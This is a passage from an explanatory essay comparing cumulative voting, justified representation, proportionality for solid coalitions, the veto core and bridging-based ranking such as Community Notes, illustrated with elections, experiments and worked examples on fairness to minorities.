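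In June 2010 Port Chester voters elected Luis Marino, a Peruvian immigrant, as the village's first Latino trustee. Engstrom, who had been an expert witness for the village, and Latinovations' *Cumulative voting system could be used to increase minority victories* (2010) both attribute his election to the new system. This is plausible, but one election after a well-publicised lawsuit can't establish it. Residents later voted 746 to 429 to make the system permanent, according to a report on Election Law Blog. Marino won the 2025 election for mayor, as News 12's *2025 Village Election Results* (2025) shows, in a race that doesn't use cumulative voting.

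*Minority Representation under Cumulative and Limited Voting* (Brockington, Donovan and colleagues, 1998) covers 79 cumulative elections in American towns, counties and school districts. Cumulative voting and the related system of limited voting, which gives people fewer votes than there are seats, produced about as much African-American representation as electoral districts did in larger places, and more in some small southern ones. The results for Latinos were less clear.

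On average, the rule also fell short of proportionality. In the cumulative elections, the largest minority averaged 31% of the voting-age population but held 0.57 of about 6.4 seats, or roughly 9%. This may be partly because many Texas councils fill only two or three seats at a time. The average across all 79 elections was 3.22 seats, and when three seats are being filled, a minority needs more than 25% of the people who actually vote to be sure of winning one.

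### Company boards

About 10% of the companies in the S&P 500 elect their boards by cumulative voting, according to Casella and colleagues. Shareholders' votes depend on how many voting shares they hold, so an investor with more than 10% of those shares can be sure of winning a seat on a nine-member board if the company fills all nine seats at once. If it fills three seats a year, the investor needs more than 25%.

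Company boards are the easiest setting for cumulative voting because a single large investor has none of M's problems with coordination or turnout. Small shareholders who agree with one another still have to find each other and choose a candidate. Opponents also argue that a divided board makes worse decisions, which is an objection to having minority directors at all, however shareholders choose them.

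### Turnout and seats in experiments

A minority that expects to lose has little reason to vote. Casella and colleagues cite a study in which minority turnout was 5% higher in places using cumulative voting than in similar places using ordinary at-large elections. But places usually adopt cumulative voting after a voting-rights dispute, and the dispute may itself raise turnout. To separate the two effects, Casella and colleagues ran an experiment in 2020 with 208 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College.

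Participants formed groups of four majority members and two or three minority members, and each group filled two or four seats. In every round, participants learned their private cost of voting, a random number from 0 to 100, and decided whether to pay it and vote. Each member of a party earned 400 if the party won all the seats, and a proportional share if it won some. Everyone played 15 rounds under each combination of voting rule and number of seats.

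With two seats, for example, the minority ran one candidate and the majority ran two. Each minority member who voted gave two votes to the minority's candidate, while each majority member who voted gave one vote to each of the majority's candidates. If only one minority member voted, the majority therefore needed three voters to win both seats, compared with two under the ordinary rule.

These are the changes that Casella and colleagues' regressions imply when a group moves from the ordinary rule to cumulative voting, in percentage points:

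| Minority members and seats | Minority turnout | Majority turnout | Minority share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6, two seats | +23.6 | +0.8 | +15.8 |
| 2 of 6, four seats | +14.9 | +2.8 | +19.9 |
| 3 of 7, two seats | +8.7 | −12.9 | +19.5 |
| 3 of 7, four seats | +6.5 | −2.7 | +21.7 |

Minority turnout and seats rose in all four cases. The theory also predicted lower majority turnout in each case, but majority turnout clearly fell in only one. With two minority members and two seats, the majority voted more than predicted, which kept the minority's share of seats well below the predicted 42%, although that share still more than doubled.

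This is good evidence that the rule itself can draw a minority to the polls. But the groups were very small, so one vote often changed the result, and Casella and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain turnout in large elections. The experimenters also removed the hardest part of cumulative voting by setting the best number of candidates for each party and having the software divide votes equally, so participants couldn't split their support by mistake. Casella and colleagues defend this by arguing that party leaders usually solve these problems in practice, but M has no party leaders.

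Earlier laboratory studies looked mainly at how people divide their votes. Elisabeth Gerber, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Rietz (1998) studied elections for two seats in which a united minority faced a majority that disagreed about its own candidates. David Cooper and Arthur Zillante (2012) placed several candidates and voters along a range of opinions with no parties, a setup closer to a comment platform. Neither experiment charged people for voting, so they can't show an effect on turnout.

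### Letting voters define their own groups

The legal scholar Lani Guinier gave the best-known defence of cumulative voting in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). She argued that majority rule is fair when majorities shift, so that people who lose on one issue can expect to win on another, but that it leaves a minority powerless if the same bloc always wins. In a review, Arthur Eisenberg, then legal director of the New York Civil Liberties Union, connected her argument to John Stuart Mill, who wanted every section of the public to be represented in proportion to its size.

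Guinier preferred cumulative voting to districts drawn for minorities because it lets voters define their own groups. Officials who draw such a district decide which people belong together, usually by race and address. Residents who don't share the local majority's views lose there, and members of the minority who live elsewhere gain nothing. With cumulative voting, people form a group by supporting the same candidate, and they can form a different one at the next election. FairVote's *Cumulative Voting and the Voting Rights Act* lists Republicans, Black voters and people who care strongly about the site of the next landfill as examples of such groups.

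In 1993 President Clinton nominated Guinier to head the Justice Department's civil rights division, then withdrew the nomination after opponents attacked her as a "quota queen". *Lani Guinier and Dilemmas of Democracy* (1995) describes the campaign against her. Cumulative voting reserves no seats and treats every voter alike, so the "quota" label doesn't fit it.

Her argument applies well to M, because any division into left and right would split its members. But voters can form groups only around the candidates on the ballot, and voters with the support of an organisation can do this much more easily.

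### Too many candidates or too few

A party can lose seats by nominating the wrong number of candidates. Suppose 60 voters support one party and 40 support another in an election for five seats, and each voter has five votes. If the larger party nominates five candidates and its supporters spread their votes evenly, each candidate gets 60 votes. The smaller party can then win three of the five seats by running three candidates, who get about 67 votes each. The larger party could have guaranteed itself three seats by nominating only three candidates. But if the smaller party nominates only one candidate, it wastes most of its 200 votes and misses a second seat it was sure to win.

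Minority voters also need to concentrate their votes on the minority's candidates. Brockington and colleagues cite surveys from one city in which 36% of Latino voters gave at least one vote to a non-Latino candidate. Some of them may simply have liked that candidate, but a minority close to the threshold may fail to win a seat if many of its voters do this. Its members also have to turn out at about the same rate as everyone else. A minority needs much less organisation in a district drawn to give it a large majority.

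Defenders reply that coordination is often harder for the majority. A small minority can nominate one candidate and tell everyone to give that candidate all their votes, while the majority has to choose the right number of nominees and balance its votes among them. Parties in Illinois learned to do this, and Peoria's ballot divides the votes automatically. Another solution is limited voting with one vote per voter, which keeps the threshold at $1/(S+1)$ and makes it impossible to split a ballot. The school board in Euclid, Ohio, adopted this system after a lawsuit. In the first election, the candidate whom African-American voters clearly preferred won a seat, although the only African-American candidate lost.

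None of this would help M much on a platform where its members are strangers. Even with one vote each, five of them might vote for one wording of z and five for another.

### Weaker competition

Good coordination creates a different problem, because it can leave voters with little to decide. If two parties nominate $G$ and $g$ candidates for $S$ seats, and $G+g \geq S$, only $G+g-S$ seats are contested. In a three-seat Illinois district where everyone expected a 2–1 split, the stronger party could nominate two candidates and the weaker party one, so no seat would be contested in the general election.

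Recent elections under cumulative voting have varied in competitiveness. In Chilton County in 2024, all seven candidates for the school board, which also uses cumulative voting, were unopposed. But so were many candidates for other offices on the same ballot, and in the commission race, 11 candidates ran for seven seats and two incumbents lost. Daily Voice reported eight candidates for six seats in a Port Chester election that produced three Democratic and three Republican trustees. Elections in single-member districts can be just as uncompetitive when one party dominates, so it isn't clear that cumulative voting reduces competition overall.

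### A seat without influence

A minority that wins one of seven seats can still lose every vote on the commission by six to one. Guinier had criticised the focus on electing Black representatives for neglecting what happens to them once they are in office, and she also considered changes to how legislatures make decisions, including minority vetoes.

One reply is that a representative in the minority can still raise problems that the others would miss, trade support on matters that divide them, and sometimes cast the deciding vote. Pildes and Donoghue (1995), in *Cumulative Voting in the United States*, studied the rule's record in Chilton County, and Casella and colleagues cite their work as evidence that cumulative voting is associated with more public goods for minority communities. That association doesn't establish that the voting rule was the cause.

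How much the objection matters depends on what the seats are for. A council makes decisions by majority vote, so a seat gives M only a chance to influence those decisions. If M wanted z on a page of comments so that others would read it, a place on the page is most of what M wanted.

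## Blocking and representation compared on hard cases

When people choose a single winner, justified representation (JR) guarantees almost nothing. With one place to fill, the quota is the whole electorate, so JR applies only if all 100 people approve the same alternative. It then requires only that at least one of them approve the winner. In the running example, no statement has everyone's approval, so x, y and z all satisfy JR, and so would a statement that nobody approves. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* points out that the stronger versions of JR don't help either. The veto core still gives M some power, because six people who rank x last can block it when the list has 20 statements.

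For ranked ballots, an older definition of fair representation connects a group's claim to something it likes with a power to block something it dislikes, although the two look like different kinds of right.

### Solid coalitions

In *Voting Procedures* (1984), the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed a standard of proportional representation for ranked ballots. A coalition $T$ solidly supports a set $X$ of alternatives if every member ranks everything in $X$ above everything outside it. The members may order the alternatives within $X$ differently. Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) gives such a coalition places according to its size. In the version that Micha and Kizilkaya use, a committee $W$ with $k$ places satisfies PSC if, for every whole number $\ell \ge 1$,

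$$|T| > \ell\,\frac{n}{k+1} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad |W \cap X| \ge \min\{\ell, |X|\}.$$

For one place, a coalition must exceed a share of $1/(k+1)$, the same threshold as in cumulative voting.

If z exists in two wordings and five members of M approve each, M loses its claim under JR but can still have one under PSC. If all ten members rank both wordings above everything else, M is a solid coalition. Ten is more than 100/11, or about 9.1, so one of the wordings must get a place on the ten-place page.

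This protection is fragile. If one member ranks an outside statement between the two wordings, M is no longer solid, and the other nine members are too few to claim a place. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore propose a version called robust PSC, in which disagreement reduces a claim gradually. Let $D$ be the set of outside alternatives that at least one member of $T$ ranks above some member of $X$. A coalition large enough for $\ell$ places is then entitled to

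$$|W \cap X| \ge \min\{|X|,\ \max(0,\ \ell - |D|)\}.$$

Each intruding alternative takes one place from the coalition. A coalition of 30 with a claim to three of the ten places keeps two of them after one intrusion. M has a claim to only one place, so one intrusion still leaves it with none.

A smaller penalty would sometimes make the requirement impossible to meet. Suppose three voters rank p, q, r; q, r, p; and r, p, q, and the committee has two places. Together, the three voters are numerous enough to claim both. If the committee is p and q, it contains one member of the set {q, r}, and the only intruder on that set is p. With a penalty below one place, the voters could demand both q and r. Every other committee would have the same problem.

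### Turning the ballots upside down

Micha and Kizilkaya also extend the veto from a single winner to a complete ranking, such as a feed. Every alternative appears somewhere in a ranking, so an objection can only push it down. Suppose all of a set $X$ appears in the first $q$ places of a ranking of $m$ alternatives. Let $o$ be the number of alternatives outside $X$ that at least one member of $T$ ranks below some member of $X$. The coalition can object if

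$$o + 1 < \frac{|T|}{n}\,(m-q+1).$$

When $q = 1$ and $X$ contains only the winner, this is the ordinary blocking condition.

Now reverse every ballot and the collective ranking too. The last $m-q$ places become the first $k = m-q$ places, so none of $X$ is among the first $k$. The $o$ alternatives that members ranked below part of $X$ are now ones they rank above it, which makes them the set $D$. The objection becomes

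$$|T| > (|D|+1)\,\frac{n}{k+1}.$$

This describes a coalition that has no member of $X$, although robust PSC entitles it to at least one. The same test covers claims to several places. If a coalition has fewer places than it deserves, one can remove from $X$ the alternatives already in the first $k$ places and count them as outsiders, and the coalition is still large enough to claim one of the rest. A ranking therefore satisfies the veto condition for sets exactly when its reverse satisfies robust PSC at every cut-off on the reversed ballots.

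Micha and Kizilkaya give a profile with five voters and four alternatives that shows both sides of this result.

| Voters | Ballot | Reversed ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d | d, b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, d, b | b, d, a, c |
| 3, 4 and 5 | b, d, a, c | c, a, d, b |

Suppose the feed follows the majority and shows b, d, a, c. Voters 1 and 2 both rank the first two alternatives, b and d, below a and c. They can't object to b alone, because voter 1 ranks d below b, and 2 is not less than 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. They can't object to d alone either. But they can object to b and d together, because neither voter ranks a or c below either of them, and 1 is less than 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

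On the reversed ballots, voters 1 and 2 solidly support b and d. Two voters exceed 5/3, so b or d should be in the first two places. The reversed feed is c, a, d, b, which breaks that requirement. Changing the original feed to b, a, d, c solves both problems.

The result also gives another way to understand the ordinary veto core. Choosing one winner from 20 alternatives means choosing 19 losers, and the core gives coalitions proportional representation among the losers. With $k = 19$, a coalition needs slightly more than five of the 100 voters for each loser it names, so M's ten members can name one. This is why the number of people needed to block x rose by five with each additional alternative that any member ranked below x.

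The theorem compares two elections with opposite ballots, so M's power to block x does not give z a place. The theorem is useful because an algorithm for one problem can solve the other. For example, the single transferable vote satisfies robust PSC, and applying it repeatedly to build a ranking from the bottom up satisfies robust PSC at every cut-off. Running simultaneous veto once and listing the alternatives in reverse order of elimination can fail the veto condition for sets.

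The work is a preprint. Micha and Kizilkaya report that they used ChatGPT extensively, including to generate many of the proofs, and that they reviewed all the arguments. Readers can check the reversal result themselves, since its proof needs little more than the substitution above.

### Guarantees that exclude each other

Blocking and representation can conflict on the same ballots. Suppose a feed ranks z and ten statements like x. The ten people in M rank z first, and the other 90 rank it last. PSC requires z to be in the first ten places, since ten people exceed 100/11. The veto condition requires z to be 11th, since 1 is less than 0.9 × 2. A majority of 51 would be enough to force z into 11th place. A platform can satisfy either guarantee on any set of ballots, but here it can't satisfy both, so it has to decide whether the majority's dislike is a reason to keep z out of the first ten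 places.

A small version of the proof in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* shows how optimal flexible-voter representation, which favours people who approve many alternatives, can conflict with JR. Ten voters fill two places, and five of them approve only b. Each of the other five approves four of the alternatives c1 to c5, leaving out a different one. JR requires b, because its five supporters are a full quota. One voter in the other group then approves neither winner, whichever alternative takes the second place.

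The voter JR leaves out approves four of the six alternatives. For voters who approve that many, the best possible guarantee is that at most a fifteenth of the electorate goes without an approved winner. She alone is a tenth, so JR's choice exceeds that limit. Choosing two of c1 to c5 would satisfy her whole group but leave the five supporters of b without an approved winner. JR's choice is better here because it leaves out one person instead of five.

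Favourites and compromises can also conflict. Suppose there are five alternatives, and four voters each rank a different one first and e second. PSC requires the four favourites to fill the first four places, so e comes last. But if each voter approves her top two, JR requires e to be in the first two places. Otherwise two voters, half the electorate, would approve neither alternative in those places, although both approve e. Micha and Kizilkaya show that this tension disappears for a committee of fixed size, where one method can satisfy both robust PSC and a strong version of JR for ranked ballots. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of places.

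Bridging involves a similar choice in practice. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compared selection methods on participants' opinions. On controversial questions, bridging represented people better than ranking by engagement but usually worse than methods with a justified representation (JR) requirement. The opinions selected by JR methods had about as much consensus as those ranked highest by engagement, and less than those selected by bridging. On questions where most opinions had wide approval, representation was easier to achieve without a JR requirement.

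### A minority below the threshold

Suppose four of the 100 people share a view, two in each cluster. A statement that only they reject has a minimum approval rate of 0.96, so their objection barely lowers its bridging score. If the platform makes them a separate group, they gain a full veto. Under the veto core, they are sure of blocking something only if there are at least 26 alternatives. JR and cumulative voting each guarantee them a place only if there are at least 25 places.

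For a single decision or a short page, it is right to give the four people no guarantee. The electorate could contain 25 such groups with different demands, and ten places can't satisfy them all. Cumulative voting still gives the four people a chance, because the other voters may spread their votes badly.

A proportional right helps a minority less if the platform has counted the wrong electorate. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes fewer Community Notes in its smallest language communities, mainly because those notes receive fewer ratings. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raises the publication rate for notes in Greek from 7.76% to 11.68%, compared with 10.85% worldwide. Greek speakers are a tiny share of all raters but most of the people who can read a note in Greek. Recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would help them more than any proportional right within X's worldwide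 electorate.

### A grievance without a favourite

All ten members of M rank x last, but each has a different first choice. The veto core handles this case best, because M's members need to agree only on the worst option. Bridging does not count their objection unless M is a recognised group.

JR guarantees M nothing if its members approve ten different statements, because no statement has a quota of supporters. If they all approve the compromise y as well, JR entitles them to something they approve, but not to the removal of x. Under cumulative voting, each member can give ten votes to her favourite, but each favourite gets only those ten. The members could agree to concentrate their votes on one statement, but x may still get a place because nobody can vote against it.

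Flexible-voter representation also works without a shared favourite, but it requires voters to approve all 19 other statements. That is much more demanding than ranking x last, assuming people can reasonably rank 20 statements.

### A minority within the minority

Now suppose seven members of M want z and three want a rival statement, v, but all ten prefer both z and v to every other statement. If the seven approve only z and the three approve only v, neither group meets the JR quota of ten. Under cumulative voting, z gets at most 70 votes from M and v at most 30, so the other 90 people can defeat both by spreading their 900 votes evenly.

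PSC preserves M's claim to a place, because all ten members rank z and v above everything else. It requires the page to include one of the two, and either one satisfies it. The single transferable vote would eliminate v first and transfer its three votes to z. The larger faction then gets the place, but the three who preferred v still prefer z to everything else on the page. If M had 20 members out of 100, PSC would require both z and v, however few members preferred v.

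When the question is whether to block x, the three dissenters may want x to win. Seven people are enough to block x on a list of 20, so the dissenters can't prevent this even by joining the other 90, but the seven don't use the dissenters' votes to do it. Bridging with M as a fixed group counts the dissenters as part of M even if they object. Their three approvals out of ten give x a rate of 0.3 in M and don't affect the rates in the two large clusters. Bridging with fixed groups is the worst of the four methods for the dissenters because the platform decides which group they belong to.

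### Fake accounts

A rule that uses only ballots cannot give ten real people rights that it denies to ten fake accounts voting the same way. The rules differ in how many fake accounts an attacker needs. Suppose all 100 real people, 50 in each cluster, approve the same ten good statements. An attacker adds fake accounts either to put an advertisement on a ten-place page or to stop everyone's favourite from winning a single-winner vote.

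| Attacker's aim | Rule | Fake accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the favourite | Veto core with 20 alternatives | 6 |
| Stop the favourite | Minimum approval rate | 6 |
| Add the advertisement | Cumulative voting | 11 |
| Add the advertisement | JR | 12 |
| Add the advertisement | Minimum approval rate | 102 |

The second row is for a runner-up with 90% approval in both clusters. Six accounts that join one cluster and reject the favourite lower its rate there to 50/56, or about 0.89, which puts the runner-up ahead. If the clustering algorithm treats the fake accounts as a separate group, they can reduce the favourite's score to zero. In the last row, the accounts split evenly between the two clusters and approve only the advertisement.

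Bridging is thus much harder to exploit for promotion than JR or cumulative voting, but no harder to exploit for suppression than the veto core. Simulations of Community Notes support the point about suppression. Andreou and Sirivianos describe work by Truong and colleagues (2025), who found that small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appear. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes a study on synthetic data, apparently the same one, in which a small minority of bad actors could suppress reliable information.

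A platform should therefore check that accounts belong to different people before it offers any guarantee based on numbers. Coordination alone isn't evidence of fraud, since ten real members of M who agree to vote together have the same claim as ten who have never met. But identity checks can be a problem for minorities, because some of their members may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### A group that rejects a correct fact-check

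A post claims that a town's tap water contains dangerous amounts of lead, and a note correctly cites tests that found almost none. M distrusts the water authority and rejects the note. The other 90 people approve it. The approvals and rejections are the same as for statement x, where M's objection seemed to deserve some protection.

Bridging shows the note because the note's approval rate is 0.9 in each cluster. Bridging ignores M, which is an advantage here. But if 40 of the 50 people in one cluster reject the note, its lowest approval rate in any cluster falls to 0.2 and it stays hidden. Bridging succeeds in this case only if the mistaken belief isn't concentrated on one side of the dominant divide.

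When the choice is only whether to show the note, the veto core amounts to majority rule, so the note appears. If the platform instead chooses one of 20 proposed notes, M can block the accurate one by ranking it last. JR and cumulative voting can't remove the note from a page with ten places, but they can give M a place for a false one.

Research on Community Notes suggests that bridging has difficulty with contentious facts. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false, although notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reports that more polarising posts appear less likely to get a note that reaches consensus. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), which found that the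 system moderated polarising content too little around recent elections.

A note can stay hidden because raters disagree or because too few people rate it. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached consensus on only 11.5% of notes, but some of the rest never received the five ratings needed to leave the initial status.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

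The natural response is to use proportional guarantees for questions of value but not for questions of fact. People who choose the site of a park have to live with the result, so their interests give them a claim to some influence. The amount of lead in the water doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so a vote about it is at most evidence and should be weighted by its reliability. If 30% of raters believe a falsehood, giving it three of ten places makes the page less accurate without making it fairer to anyone.

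The argument assumes that a platform can tell the two kinds of question apart, but bridging scores can't. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore the content of statements and combine different sources of disagreement into one signal. Even a human reader may struggle, because whether a post lacks important context depends partly on what the reader considers important. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* found that, for about 69% of notes, note writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Raters were also disproportionately likely to mark notes used for debate or opinion as helpful.

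A platform can often split a mixed question into two steps, first removing inaccurate notes and then using JR to decide which accurate ones deserve space. M could then get a place for an accurate note about old pipes that the others may find dull, but not for a false claim about lead. This still requires someone to judge accuracy, and M may distrust that person as much as it distrusts the water authority.

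Proportional guarantees, which depend on a group's size, make most sense when many people have legitimate competing interests, as with park sites or public spending. They don't suit every question of value. If a proposal would publish one person's home address, she should be able to stop it without five allies. And ten people who want to insult their neighbours don't gain a right to do so by reaching a quota.

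The remaining premise is that factual votes should count according to their reliability. Ordinary people's votes can be reliable. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Allen and colleagues (2021) in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. They also cite a study in which a link to an external source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33, which suggests that raters respond to evidence as well as their politics.

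But a crowd is less informative if its members copy one another. In September 2022, Community Notes began making contributors' right to write notes depend on how often their ratings matched the final result. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the neutral point on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their ideological match with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

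Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as pressure to conform. Their evidence is suggestive, and existing users shifted more than new ones, as their explanation predicts. But Twitter changed owners in October 2022, so other changes on the platform may have contributed. Ideology may also have had less influence because people had started to rate more fairly.

One proposal gives more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and the note's general appeal. A contributor can disagree with the majority without losing influence. The method predicted held-out ratings better than the existing one. But predicting ratings is different from finding the truth, and a contributor who is consistently wrong could keep a high weight.

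### When both sides are wrong about a minority

Defenders of guarantees can reply that majorities on both sides of a divide may share a false belief about a minority. Suppose a note falsely states that M's members are exempt from a local tax. The other 90 people believe it, so the note has an approval rate of 0.9 in each cluster and a high bridging score. M's members know it is false because they pay the tax. Their veto would remove the note, which bridging would publish with apparent support from across the political spectrum.

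That is a strong objection to treating a bridging score as a test of truth, but a weaker argument for the veto, because M's members might reject the same note if they really were exempt and wanted to hide it. The ballots would be identical, so a rule that protects M from the note when it is false also lets M suppress it when it is true.

First-hand knowledge still gives a platform a reason to take M's objection seriously. The platform could use a proportional threshold to decide when an objection triggers a check of the tax rules, then keep or remove the note based on the result.
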